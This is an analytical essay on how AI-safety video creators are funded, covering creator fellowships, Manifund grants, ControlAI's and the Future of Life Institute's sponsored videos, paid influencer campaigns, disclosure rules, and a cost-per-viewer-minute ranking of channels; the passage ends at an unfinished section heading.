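Akshyae Singh, who founded Frame with Austin Chen of Manifund, had recently graduated from UCLA and turned down a consulting job after reading AI 2027. In *Find funding fast*, Manifund recalls being impressed by how cheaply AI safety videos reached people, and thinking that there ought to be "something like MATS, but for TikTok creators". (MATS is a training programme for AI safety researchers.)

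An early plan from Mox, a San Francisco workspace connected with Manifund, was more ambitious, with 20 paid fellows for three months. Mox justified the expense with an estimate that AI safety videos cost about 50 cents per hour of viewers' attention. That estimate came from existing channels. Such comparisons tend to leave out channels that failed, so a programme for newcomers would probably cost more per hour.

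It is unclear how much money fellows received. *The Frame Fellowship*, a listing on an effective altruism website, promised flights, housing, meals and a stipend, but according to a note on the page, AI generated the text. After winning a place, Sixsmith asked donors for up to $12,500 in *AI Safety Communication FRAME Fellowship* to cover flights, accommodation and food. Perhaps the stipend was small, or Frame reimbursed fellows later. Singh admits that reimbursements took much longer than planned.

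If bringing each of Frame's 11 fellows to San Francisco cost $12,500, the total would be $137,500, or about 2 cents for each of the programme's 7 million views. That excludes staff, studio and mentors, and is already slightly more per view than AI in Context's first film cost. Many of Frame's views were also of short clips, whereas the film's average viewer watched for over nine minutes. But it is unfair to judge a training programme by its first eight weeks, because it should go on producing views after it ends.

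Fellows had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, but the rule was fairly loose. According to the Post's article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, videos about workplace automation counted, so a fellow could complete the programme without mentioning extinction. Janet Oganah, who was born in Kenya and lived in London for most of her adult life, mostly posts on TikTok about AI and work. She says her audience is about 70% women and includes people in East Africa and the African diaspora. "Being in San Francisco makes you realize who is not in the room," she told the Post. Creators like Oganah are the best argument for a fellowship, because they know audiences whose trust a large channel can't easily win.

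In *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, Singh describes Frame's first cohort as a success. The fellows made 260 pieces, about three per fellow per week, which averaged 27,000 views each. Views probably varied widely. One fellow, Mateus de Sousa, went from 20,000 views per video to 200,000, and at the higher rate 35 videos would account for all 7 million of Frame's views.

De Sousa also went from 1,500 followers to over 5,000, started a YouTube channel about AI politics and holding the industry accountable, and got a job in content strategy at the Seismic Foundation. The Future of Life Institute then agreed to fund a year of full-time work. This is an impressive result for eight weeks, but de Sousa had made short videos for BlueDot Impact before the fellowship. Frame may have helped a capable person improve faster, or picked someone who was about to succeed anyway.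 Nobody can tell which without knowing how similar applicants did after Frame rejected them. Most viewers evidently didn't become followers, since de Sousa had only about 5,000 despite getting 200,000 views per video.

Singh reports that 60% of the fellows, or about seven people, received funding, contracts or partnerships afterwards. ControlAI, one of Frame's partners, was among the organizations that offered this support. This is good evidence that AI safety organizations want to hire such creators, but much weaker evidence that the public wants to watch them.

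Singh also describes results other than view counts. Veronica Hylak's videos about AI psychosis (delusions that develop or worsen during long conversations with chatbots) led three universities to contact her, and she is turning hundreds of messages from people affected into a research dataset. Michaël Trazzi organized a protest of more than 200 people outside Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The press also covered the protest.

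The second cohort ran for ten weeks because fellows had found eight too short. Frame chose 14 people from hundreds of applicants, and many had more impressive careers than the first fellows. They included a former CNBC correspondent, an investigative journalist who had worked for The New York Times, and the founder of EO, an interview channel with over a million subscribers that had been a partner of the first fellowship. Frame is therefore now more a way to persuade professionals to change subject than a school for beginners. That may well be more effective, but it will be even harder to tell how much of the fellows' later success is due to the training.

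Six of the 14 fellows were to work with organizations, including the Center for AI Safety, MATS and Andon Labs, the company whose shop SciencePetr covered. The others planned their own projects, such as a show called *10 Humans vs AI* and interviews with strangers on the streets of San Francisco. A fellow who works with an organization gets expert help and good material, but is in a poor position to criticize that organization's work.

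The second cohort finished on 15 November 2026. Singh published the first cohort's results in June, roughly 11 weeks after it ended, so comparable figures for the second might appear around the end of January 2027. The two cohorts have trained 25 creators, and Singh hopes to train more than 120 within a year of the June report.

### A month of posting about anything

Aella, a writer and sex worker who conducts amateur surveys, ran the Plz Don't Kill Us fellowship with Ronny Fernandez of Lighthaven, the Berkeley venue where the fellows lived. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, paid part of the cost. Fellows had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day, and anyone who missed a midnight deadline had to leave. Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us* reports that the videos could be about anything, provided they were not needlessly cruel or "neglectfully misinformed".

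The organizers also asked applicants whether they would rather have sex with a dead cow or a live one. One organizer, known as keltan, said the question let people who would be shocked by the other fellows rule themselves out. Gazetteer SF's *Aella wants to know how you’d defile a cow* reports that the question featured heavily in online discussions of the programme, where some people wondered what the catch was and others called the programme a cult. Nearly every fellow interviewed by Transformer had applied because of Aella.

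The fellows included a Chilean law student with nearly 100,000 followers for science videos in Spanish, an opera singer, and Avalon Warren, who had more than 1.3 million followers for posts about hair, makeup and fashion. The organizers repeatedly told the fellows that they didn't have to mention AI. The organizers hoped that some would become popular as themselves, earn their audiences' trust and perhaps choose to talk about AI later. They also hoped to end up with famous friends, whom keltan said they could call on if they ever needed to.

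Most of the fellows did not go viral. The most viewed video in the programme's feed was a joke about a friend who texts her ex-boyfriend. Avisha NessAiver, already an experienced science communicator, got more than 6 million views for a TikTok about AI that debunked exaggerated claims about how much water data centres use. The correction may be useful, but it gives viewers one less reason to worry about AI. Warren's post about a security breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, was closer to what the organizers wanted.

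The organizers hoped to get more views per dollar than advertising would have bought. If nearly 60 people each took the $2,000 stipend that Gazetteer SF reported, the stipends alone cost almost $120,000. Manifund's *Grow an AI safety TikTok channel to reach tens of millions* puts the price of TikTok advertising at $5 to $15 per thousand views, so the same money would buy between 8 million and 24 million views. If NessAiver's video is counted, it brings the programme most of the way to 8 million. When Transformer published its article, the organizers had not completed a full review but had already put an "apply for next time" button on the website.

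Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the videos, many of them not about AI, and never saw one that argued against taking the risk of extinction seriously, though the reporter did not count the videos systematically. Fernandez said he would encourage fellows to make videos making that argument if they wanted to. With so many fellows free to say anything, one might expect a few to disagree with their hosts. Many fellows also made posters for a protest against the AI race.

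Fernandez had a plausible explanation for why the fellows' views converged. "It's really hard to run a fellowship that's not an indoctrination camp," he said, and fellows who think the organizers are cool have a reason to agree with them. Selection must also have played a part, because someone who finds the idea of AI extinction ridiculous is less likely to attend a July programme called Plz Don't Kill Us. Frame's mentors also share a view of AI, so its fellows may converge in the same way. To get a real range of opinion, a programme probably has to recruit people who disagree.

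CJ the X, a video essayist who mentored the fellows, doubted the programme could ever reach people who did not already agree with its founders. CJ thinks people need a moral argument, for example that billionaires are evil (for the left) or that AI weakens traditional families (for the right). The organizers had avoided politics and chosen fellows with varied views, so they had no opponent to blame. A fellow who attended the protest said it gave her "the ick" and expected her friends to feel the same.

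This is a prediction, but Seismic's research gives it some support, since the public worried more about jobs and human relationships than about extinction. The Future of Life Institute's "race-to-replace" is the sort of accusation CJ thought was missing. It could also drive away viewers who like the technology companies. Critics already accuse such programmes of manufacturing a grassroots movement.

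### Small grants through Manifund

Creators can also raise money publicly on Manifund, where applicants post proposals with a minimum and a target amount. Donors pledge money and get it back if the project misses its minimum or Manifund rejects it. Since 2023, Manifund has also run a regranting programme, in which selected people decide where to give money. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes giving as "hits-based", meaning that a few great successes can justify many grants that achieve little. This approach suits online video, where a handful of uploads usually get most of the views.

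Months before Frame, Trazzi asked Manifund's donors for $2,000 a week to post one to three clips a day, cut from interviews with people such as Hinton and Sam Altman. He expected 325,000 to 500,000 views a week. By his own count, the clips got 5 million views in the first four weeks, at a cost of $1.60 per thousand. Nearly a quarter of those views came from one clip of Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive.

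Abramovitch refused to contribute because he thought students or people in poorer countries could do the work for a quarter or a fifth of the price. Spartz replied that he had talked to about 100 people who wanted to make such content, and that Trazzi was among the five most knowledgeable. He added that channels normally take years to attract an audience. The view counts support Spartz, at least if the aim of paying $2,000 a week was to get views. But another commenter observed that some of the most popular clips hardly touched on AI safety and that none included a call to action. One clip of Altman's remarks on the privacy of ChatGPT conversations had 600,000 views. Chen gave a small amount but wondered how far someone can shape a story by selecting other people's words.

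These donors had already paid most of the $143,000 for Trazzi's documentary about a Californian AI bill. Less familiar applicants can struggle to raise money on Manifund. Sixsmith had raised nothing with 19 days left. Singh (2025), in *The first AI Safety Creator Affiliate Program*, proposed paying more than 100 small creators $100 to $400 per video, depending on views, and had raised nothing with six days left. Singh's team would give the creators talking points and check their videos before publication, which is more control than the Future of Life Institute asks for. Singh hoped to learn whether threatening or hopeful messages work better. However, the creators would choose their own approach, so one kind of message might get more views only because more popular creators chose it.

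For Humanity is a podcast by John Sherman, a former investigative television reporter who worries about his twins' future. Dads Against AGI, the organization behind it, had raised about $30,000 in a year, mostly from its audience, when it asked Manifund's donors to pay for advertisements on Google and YouTube. It planned to promote full episodes and short videos that begin with a meme or a life tip and end with a warning about AGI.

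The application claims that some of these videos turn 20% to 30% of their viewers into subscribers. AI in Context's first film converted about 2% of its views into subscribers. No outside evidence supports the higher figure, and the application is inconsistent about the podcast's subscriber count, which it gives as more than 100,000 in one place and more than 50,000 in another. Even if the rate is right, people who subscribed after watching a video of life tips may have little interest in long interviews about human extinction, and YouTube would then register that they ignore new episodes.

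Dads Against AGI applied for funding through Manifund and aimed to reach a million subscribers within six to nine months. In response to a question about how the project was most likely to fail, the applicant wrote, "I will not fail. I do not fail. I cannot fail."

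## Paying established YouTubers, and the dispute over the money

The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and the first months of 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. One video it paid for on another channel in 2025 had 1.6 million views, and a SciShow episode it sponsored had 1.8 million.

ControlAI campaigns for national laws and an international agreement to ban superintelligence, and its staff spend much of their time briefing lawmakers. It had fewer than 15 staff between December 2024 and January 2026, the period covered by its published results (ControlAI, 2026). Running a channel like AI in Context, which has four full-time staff, would have occupied more than a quarter of the team, and the channel might not have found an audience. ControlAI instead worked on 14 videos with creators who had a combined total of more than 20 million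 subscribers. That total includes about 8 million from SciShow and counts anyone who subscribes to two of the channels twice.

### What ControlAI's collaborations look like

The Inquirer does not identify the video with 1.6 million views, but it gives "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You" as an example of the titles. The trick is presumably to send a lawmaker a message with ControlAI's online tool. Other collaborations are better documented, and ControlAI had a large part in the writing for at least one.

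Arthur Frost, a writer at Rational Animations, wrote the script of *What If AI Just Keeps Getting Smarter?* with ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti. They adapted it from *The Compendium*, an online text about extinction risk. ControlAI then gave "extensive feedback and rounds of iteration", according to Rational Animations' *RA x ControlAI video*. The video opens with the 2023 expert statement on extinction and the question of how AI could get from ChatGPT to something that could kill everyone on Earth. It essentially presents ControlAI's argument in animated form.

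Dave Farina of Professor Dave Explains usually debunks flat-Earthers and opponents of vaccines. His summer 2025 video, *Will Artificial Intelligence Destroy Humanity?*, ended by directing viewers to ControlAI. In a follow-up interview with Miotti, *Superintelligent AI*, Farina says that this subject differs from his others because it concerns uncertain predictions, that he does not know exactly what he thinks, and that he knows very little about technology. He raises several common objections, including that AI is only fancy autocomplete, that people could pull the plug, and that AI companies talk about extinction to inflate their value. Miotti answers the last by saying that if Apple started a nuclear weapons programme, nobody would assume it was a way to sell iPhones.

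In his introduction, Farina describes the earlier call to action but doesn't say whether money was involved. That omission isn't evidence that ControlAI paid him. The interview does illustrate a risk of promoting a message through another creator's channel. Farina's viewers trust him because he has been right about vaccines and the shape of the Earth, but that is little evidence of good judgement on a subject he finds confusing.

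A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the *RA x ControlAI video* post worried that viewers might follow ControlAI into other campaigns, such as one to ban deepfakes, without realizing that the group supported the ban mainly to slow AI down. The commenter thought these viewers would have been "taken advantage of", and that this would make later cooperation on AI risk harder. ControlAI's current campaign gives little support to this accusation of bad faith, since the group openly tells lawmakers that it wants to prevent superintelligence because it fears extinction. But the commenter is right that a channel lends its reputation to whatever the sponsor does next.

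### Hank Green's doubts

The SciShow episode, *We've Lost Control of AI*, is the best known of the collaborations because its presenter, Hank Green, is famous and doesn't share the sponsor's main belief. In a statement quoted by the Inquirer, Green said he wanted viewers to understand an increasingly powerful technology by hearing a variety of views. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI companies' hype, with Bernie Sanders, and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wrote, "I lean toward, 'it's silly to think AI would kill us'", but added that he was a very optimistic person and that the technology was very weird.

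A presenter can honestly present an episode like this without expecting AI to kill anyone, if they think that nobody properly understands these systems and that governments should supervise them. But the sponsor's case rests on extinction, so a presenter who doubts it has to decide how much of that case to include. In *Zebras all the way down*, the blogger fromjason describes watching Green's monologue three times and writing down the names Anthropic, Center for AI Safety and ControlAI, which sounded official and urgent. The blogger felt that something was missing but couldn't say what. Other critics objected to the episode's comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project, and said that talk of extinction distracts from disinformation and corporate accountability.

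ControlAI has not published its fees. Drew Spartz estimates that sponsors pay $30,000 to $70,000 per million views, which would make 1.8 million views worth roughly $54,000 to $126,000. ControlAI may have paid less if it agreed on a price before the episode became popular, or more because most sponsors buy a minute of a video, not its whole subject.

An established channel doesn't guarantee a large audience either. The Future of Life Institute also partnered with SciShow on an episode called *AI Doesn't Need To Be Self-Aware To Be Dangerous*, presented by Stefan Chin. An index of YouTube videos recorded about 195,000 views for it, when the channel had 8.27 million subscribers. The index may have recorded that count early, but if the total stayed near it, ControlAI's episode on the same channel had about nine times as many views. At 195,000 views, a sponsor that paid $54,000 to $126,000 would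 have spent 28 to 65 cents per view.

### From viewers to lawmakers

ControlAI asks viewers to write to their representatives rather than subscribe to a channel. It reports that more than 30,000 people have used its tools to send over 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers, or about five per person. An American who writes to both senators and a representative sends three.

The report does not break down the messages by where people heard about the campaign. If all 30,000 had come from viewers of the two most popular videos, which had 3.4 million views combined, the rate would be about one message per 113 views. The real rate for those videos must be lower, because ControlAI made a dozen others and also has a mailing list.

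The mailing list may be the most valuable thing the videos produce. Sponsors normally lose touch with viewers when the episode ends, but ControlAI can contact people again once they have used its tool. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an outside assessment, puts the list at more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in the UK. The UK subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails, which the assessment credits with winning about five to ten parliamentary supporters.

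This is a small effect compared with that of meetings. More than 110 British lawmakers support the campaign, and ControlAI says about half of those it briefs later support it. At that rate, its staff could win five to ten supporters by briefing 10 to 20 people. An email might still persuade a lawmaker to accept a meeting or take one more seriously, which the estimate of direct effects would not include. According to the assessment, the emails came mostly in the second half of 2025 and don't explain most of the support in Parliament.

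ControlAI has since briefed many more lawmakers, 279 by March 2026, and over 90 congressional offices in the United States. One of its British supporters has proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would recognize superintelligence as a threat to national security. ControlAI could have made this progress in Britain without SciShow. Popular videos will probably be more useful to it in the United States, where its small staff cannot meet as large a share of lawmakers.

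### A film star, free advice and payment per view

The Future of Life Institute collaborated with a YouTube channel before ControlAI did. In the summer of 2024, the institute announced that it had helped the channel Pindex produce a video in which the actor Stephen Fry describes the risks of increasingly powerful AI. In the announcement, the institute calls Pindex a partner and gives no price. Fry probably attracted people who would not have clicked on a video from the institute, much as Green did for ControlAI.

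CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, advises creators on their videos. One of these videos passed 4 million views, more than the two ControlAI hits combined. If a popular creator already wants to cover the subject, advice can cost very little because it takes only some of an expert's time, though the creator is free to ignore it.

Akshyae Singh's proposed affiliate programme would have paid creators $100 for a video with 5,000 to 50,000 views, $200 for 50,000 to 100,000, and $400 for anything above that, with views counted seven days after publication. Singh describes the lowest tier as costing $2 to $4 per thousand views, but that holds only for videos with at least 25,000 views. A video with 5,000 would have cost $20 per thousand. A video with a million would have cost 40 cents per thousand, so the programme would have depended on some videos getting far more views than their payment tier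 required.

Payment by views also rewards whatever gets clicks. Singh's first ten creators had made at least 15 videos with over a million views in total. One was about whether AI would choose Christians or atheists, and another reported that a GPT model valued Donald Trump's life at a tiny fraction of an ordinary American's. These may be decent introductions to the fact that models acquire values nobody chose, but viewers might easily remember only the part about Trump. Singh's check before publication would catch false statements but not a bad choice of subject.

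### The offer to Sabine Hossenfelder

In September 2026 the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder told her YouTube audience that someone had offered her money to say that AI would kill everyone. The fullest description of the offer is in a Chinese article, Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (roughly, "Who is making us anxious about AI?", 2026). According to Huxiu, a lobbying firm offered her a high fee but would not reveal who was paying. The firm had already written the script and chosen which papers she should cite, which warnings she should repeat and how frightened she should look, and it left her little room to change anything. Hossenfelder refused. She also said that people were paying for optimistic videos about AI, and that creators disclosed hardly any of these deals.

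The physics blogger 4gravitons (2026), in *Everybody Who Isn’t “Viewers Like You”*, gives a much more ordinary account of the approach, attributing it to effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement, some of whom give YouTubers grants for educational videos about AI risk. The blogger argues that the pitch would have been "totally reasonable" for other creators, since companies, foundations and government departments have long paid for television to teach children particular things, and nobody thinks this corrupts *Sesame Street*. In the blogger's view, Hossenfelder was the wrong person to ask because her viewers come for her judgement of scientific claims, as they might go to a journalist.

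The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because one describes an educational grant and the other a finished script paid for by an anonymous client. Neither account names the firm or an organization behind it, and there is no basis for connecting the offer to ControlAI or the Future of Life Institute. The terms Huxiu describes also don't match the institute's grants to creators, since the institute doesn't write their scripts and requires them to disclose the money.

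The blogger 4gravitons writes that people trust grants for children's television partly because "the topics aren't new", so there is little for a funder to bias. By that reasoning, the comparison with *Sesame Street* holds for a video explaining how companies train a neural network, but not for one arguing that AI will kill everyone, a claim on which Green and his own sponsor disagree. A creator who takes money to make that claim needs to be at least as careful as a journalist, even if the channel is normally educational.

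### The charge of a manufactured movement

David Sacks, the former White House AI and crypto czar, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums) backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump accuse the movement of holding back American progress and promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. When the Plz Don't Kill Us fellowship opened for applications, the investor Marc Andreessen called the movement's inner circle "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". According to Transformer, his own firm had just run an eight-week course for content creators.

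Safety groups have made the same charge against their opponents. The newsletter that announced Stephen Fry's video also recommended an article about Meta using a "dark money group" to advertise against AI regulation.

Sacks is right that donors have spent a lot of money, hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade, but most of it went to elite institutions, so the total gives little indication of how much creators received. If the money had manufactured public opinion, the public would presumably worry most about what the donors worry about, yet existential risk came last in the Seismic Foundation's research. The movement is therefore a poor explanation for public anger about jobs.

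That defence is weakening, because safety groups have begun to campaign on jobs and families too. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute launched Protect What's Human, with an initial budget of up to $8 million. Most of the money seems to have gone on advertising in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Huxiu describes two advertisements that show farmers, carpenters and children on bicycles, and almost no technology. The campaign also quotes Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. Huxiu accepts that her grief is genuine but objects to its use in a lobbying campaign.

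People First, the public relations firm that runs the campaign, also recruits creators. On its page, the firm asks for builders, teachers, parents, musicians, veterans and ordinary hard-working families, who don't need many followers. It gives them a common message and pays them for each post within 10 to 15 working days. This is closer to what critics mean by a manufactured movement than anything ControlAI did with SciShow. Hank Green is widely known to be a professional presenter, whereas a teacher's post about protecting human work is persuasive largely because it looks like the teacher's own idea. The teacher may well believe every word, but viewers need to know that the post was paid for.

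Huxiu's other evidence is less damaging. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety advertised a social media job at $120,000 to $160,000 a year. The duties included planning posts, joining discussions in comments and contacting creators who might spread the center's material. Most organizations with a communications department do much the same, though the advertisement's phrase for it, building an "amplifier network", sounds sinister.

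The fellows at Plz Don't Kill Us were mostly unbothered when Transformer's reporter put the charge to them. One, who gave his name as Camden, said, "That does fit the technical definition. Like, sure." Another, Wyn, argued that artists have always needed resources and that audiences still decide whether they like the result. This is a fair answer about talent, but it doesn't address whether audiences know who provided the resources. Their mentor CJ the X was harsher than most of them, calling the programme "another multi-million-dollar thing happening on a compound in California".

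Transformer's reporter concluded that the charge was a distraction from a larger problem, the programme's lack of a moral argument. Transformer has some connection to the movement, since its publisher runs a fellowship for journalists that the same article lists among the movement's efforts to inform the public. Merve Hickok, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, criticized both sides. She told the Inquirer that the money has polarized the subject, and that policymakers now treat AI safety as something to embrace or resist when the technology's effects on civil rights need more attention.

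### Build American AI

Build American AI pays influencers to make the opposite case. According to Huxiu, citing WIRED's reporting, the group offered TikTok creators with medium-sized followings $5,000 per video. It gave them scripts saying that AI safety regulation would make the United States lose the technology race, and they could expect payment within days of posting.

The group's money comes from Leading the Future, a super PAC that says it has received over $140 million in donations and commitments. It had $51 million in cash in April 2026. Its donors and early backers include OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the AI company Perplexity, and Andreessen's firm. OpenAI told WIRED that it has no organizational link to the super PAC and has given it no company money. The $140 million covers much more than influencers, so it is a poor guide to what creators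 earn, as are the safety movement's hundreds of millions.

The price per video is more informative. Singh reports that short-form creators usually charge $2 to $5 per thousand views, so $5,000 should buy 1 million to 2.5 million views, far more than most videos from a medium-sized account receive. Build American AI was apparently paying creators extra to read a political script. It offered at least 12 times Singh's top payment, although his creators would have written their own videos.

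### What creators have to disclose

Regulators wrote most disclosure rules for people selling products. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission says people who endorse a product should disclose any payment from the seller, or other connection to it, that viewers wouldn't expect and that might affect how much they trust the endorsement. The disclosure must be hard to miss, and for a video it should appear in the video itself, not only in the description. The endorsement must also reflect the person's honest opinion. But the commission regulates commerce, and a YouTuber who asks viewers to support a law generally isn't selling anything. Election law requires notices on many political advertisements, but it mainly concerns candidates and does not clearly cover payments to influencers.

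British rules go somewhat further. Advertisements must be recognizable to viewers, and the advertising code treats a creator's video as an advertisement if a sponsor paid for it and had some control over the content. The code also covers advertisements by campaign groups, except those mainly meant to influence an election or referendum. If the sponsor pays but has no control over the content, consumer law may still require a label, though again mostly when something is for sale. Official guidance recommends the label "Ad" over phrases such as "in association with".

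YouTube's rule suits campaign videos better because it applies whether or not there is a product. Creators must tick a box if a third party has financed all or part of a video, and YouTube then shows viewers the words "Includes paid promotion" for the first few seconds.

| Case | Payment | Sponsor's part in the script | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciShow and ControlAI | Paid, amount not public | Not public | The video names ControlAI, according to fromjason |
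| SciShow and the Future of Life Institute | Amount not public | Not public | The description begins by naming the institute as a partner |
| Rational Animations and ControlAI | Described only as a partnership | ControlAI's founder helped write it | A forum post explains ControlAI's part |
| Pindex and the Future of Life Institute | Not public | The institute "helped to produce" the video | The institute told its newsletter's readers |
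| Singh's proposed programme | $100–$400 per video | Talking points and a check before publication | The proposal does not mention any |
| Build American AI | $5,000 per video | Supplied the script | Huxiu does not report any |
| Offer to Hossenfelder | High, amount not public | Supplied the script | She refused, so there was no video |

SciShow was fairly open about who supported the two episodes. Critics of the ControlAI episode easily found out who had sponsored it. The description of the other episode opens by saying SciShow made it "in partnership with the Future of Life Institute", and links to the institute's article on why people can't just switch off a dangerous AI. British guidance recommends a plainer word than "partnership", and American guidance recommends putting the notice in the episode as well.

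Rational Animations told its forum readers that the sponsor's founder helped write the script, which a label doesn't normally reveal and none of these rules require. If the sponsor paid, the video would also count as an advertisement under the British code. Videos from Singh's programme clearly would, since it combines payment with approval before publication, and so would Build American AI's videos if they were aimed at British viewers. The law on this kind of political message is much weaker in the United States, where Build American AI operates.

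YouTube's label shows that somebody paid, but not who. This matters more for politics than for shopping, because the sponsor of a headphone advertisement is obvious from the name on the headphones. If Hossenfelder had accepted the offer and ticked the box, she would have followed YouTube's rule, but neither she nor her viewers would have known whose opinion she was presenting.

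## An attempt to rank the channels by attention per dollar

A donor funding AI-risk videos can choose between cinematic films, animations, podcasts and daily clips. On 5 September 2025, Trazzi (2025) asked in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* whether anyone had published estimates to help with choices like this. GiveWell is a charity evaluator that lets donors inspect its spreadsheets and change the assumptions. Most replies were discouraging. Commenters wrote that the inputs would be largely made up, that changing them would radically change the results, and that the field moves faster than anyone can study it. Austin Chen of Manifund added that publishing criticism takes thick skin in a field where everybody knows everybody, but said Manifund would probably publish something rudimentary soon.

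A week later Chen and Marcus Abramovitch, who selects grants for Manifund, published a ranking of AI safety channels. Neither was neutral. Chen disclosed in Abramovitch's newsletter edition that videos were among Manifund's most popular projects and that Manifund might start a fellowship for creators. Abramovitch had publicly criticized the funding of Trazzi's TikTok clips. The clips ranked near the bottom, and Trazzi became the study's most thorough critic.

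### The formula

The study's unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, or QAVM. A channel's score is the number of QAVMs it produces per dollar:

**QAVM per dollar = (views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost**

The first three terms give the minutes people spent watching, and the other three are weights that the evaluator chooses.

Qa is the quality of the audience. A random person from anywhere in the world counts as 1, and people count for more if they have more influence, money or talent, or are at a turning point in their careers. Abramovitch expects values between 0.1 and 100, mostly from 1 to 10, though an audience of only the US president might score a billion. He gave every channel at least 2 because people who watch such videos have internet access and free time.

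Qf measures the fidelity of a video's message, which combines the message's importance with how well viewers receive it. An average Robert Miles video is the reference, with a Qf of 1. If an evaluator would trade four minutes of another video for one minute of a Miles video, the other video gets a Qf of 0.25. Values normally range from 0.01 to 10.

Qm is how closely a video's message matches the evaluator's values, from −1 to 1. Suppose an evaluator most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety and thinks a call to pause AI is half as good. A video calling for a pause then gets 0.5, and one calling for AI to be developed as fast as possible gets −1.

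A newsletter reader suggested using Anthropic's videos as the reference because Miles is at the top of the field. That would multiply every channel's Qf by the same number, so the ranking would not change.

To estimate minutes watched, Abramovitch wrote a script that collected the views and length of every video on a channel, and applied his assumed share of 33% unless creators sent him their own figures. He included the market value of unpaid work in a channel's costs and subtracted its revenue. Subtracting revenue triples the score of Cognitive Revolution, an interview podcast with costs of about $750,000 and revenue of about $500,000. A channel that broke even would have an infinite score, and Abramovitch admits that the podcast "somewhat breaks my formulas".

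### Robert Miles's score

Miles is a convenient example because his Qf is 1 by definition. Abramovitch estimated that people had watched 31.6 million minutes of Miles's videos. Abramovitch also found records of about $300,000 in grants to Miles over three years, took this as $100,000 a year, and multiplied by the ten or so years Miles had been making videos to get $1 million. That is 31.6 minutes per dollar. Miles's audience weight was 12, and the product of his three weights was also 12, so his Qm must have been 1. Multiplying 31.6 by 12 gives 379 QAVM per dollar.

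Because the weights are multiplied together, halving the audience weight to 6 halves the score to 190, and halving either of the other weights would do the same. Small disagreements about the weights compound, so if each of a channel's three weights could reasonably be half or twice the chosen value, its highest possible score is 64 times its lowest.

Miles's weight of 12 came largely from conversations. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and all of them mentioned Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of him. Abramovitch met most of the people he asked at Mox, the San Francisco workspace, and at a weekly social event, so they were mainly people already close to the field. Their answers show that Miles reached some of the right people, but not what his average viewer is like. Trazzi thought people named Miles because he was the first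 AI safety YouTuber. Another commenter, Nick Laing, thought 12 was too high. Abramovitch thought it might be too low, since the average American earns about seven times the world average and Miles's audience is unusually technical.

Miles then corrected the other inputs. His channel's real watch time was 46.4 million minutes. He had appeared in many videos on Computerphile, a channel about computer science, and a modified version of the script gave an estimate of another 97.3 million minutes for them. Excluding early Computerphile videos, which his grants had not caused, reduces that estimate to 74.8 million. He also believed he had received only about $300,000 in total.

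| Version of Miles's data | Viewer-minutes | Cost | Minutes per dollar | QAVM per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch's estimate | 31.6 million | $1 million | 32 | 379 |
| The same with Qa halved | 31.6 million | $1 million | 32 | 190 |
| Actual watch time of his own channel | 46.4 million | $1 million | 46 | 557 |
| With later Computerphile videos | 121.2 million | $1 million | 121 | 1,455 |
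| The same at Miles's own cost figure | 121.2 million | $300,000 | 404 | 4,849 |

Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles gave up while funding himself. This is consistent with how the study treated other creators, so the last row is probably too generous. The Computerphile rows also leave out whatever that channel spent on filming and building its audience. But a fund manager pointed out that some of the grants had paid for projects other than videos. The third row is the safest correction, and it raises Miles's score by nearly half.

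### The order of the channels

Michael Dickens, another commenter, used the study's spreadsheet to rank ten channels by views per dollar, and then by combinations of views and minutes. The minutes in the table below are approximate because most are calculated backward from Dickens's combined scores. They exclude the quality weights and creators' later corrections. For the last column, Dickens divided each channel's views per dollar and minutes per dollar by their ten-channel averages, then took the geometric mean of the two results.

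| Channel | Viewer-minutes per dollar | Views per dollar | Rank on both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | 360 | 36 | 1 |
| Species | 350 | 35 | 2 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 250 | 23 | 4 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 170 | 35 | 3 |
| The AI Risk Network | 140 | 8 | 6 |
| The Inside View (Trazzi's YouTube channel) | 60 | 7 | 7 |
| Robert Miles | 32 | 7 | 8 |
| Rational Animations | 30 | 5 | 9 |
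| Doom Debates | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| Trazzi's TikTok channel | 18 | 217 | 5 |

Miles gains most from the weights. After applying them, Abramovitch listed Species, Cognitive Revolution and well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes among the most cost-effective options. He estimated that good channels get roughly 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar. Rational Animations came eighth with or without the weights, mainly because it had spent about $4.4 million, more than all the others combined.

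The Future of Life Institute podcast ranks too high. Trazzi noticed that the study had divided the views of the institute's whole channel, about 17 million, by a cost of $500,000 that seemed to cover only the podcast. About 12 million of those views came from three videos about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. The podcast had about 1 million, or two views per dollar instead of 35. Abramovitch confirmed that he had used figures for the whole channel and agreed that they were very uncertain.

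AI in Context's position depended on one film. Dickens suggested a statistical adjustment that would rank a channel with a single hit closer to the average until it had made more videos. AI in Context has since released a second film, which cost 39 cents per hour of viewing, or about 154 minutes per dollar, according to 80,000 Hours (2025). That is less than half the first film's figure in the table but more than most of the other channels achieved.

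### Compared with buying attention

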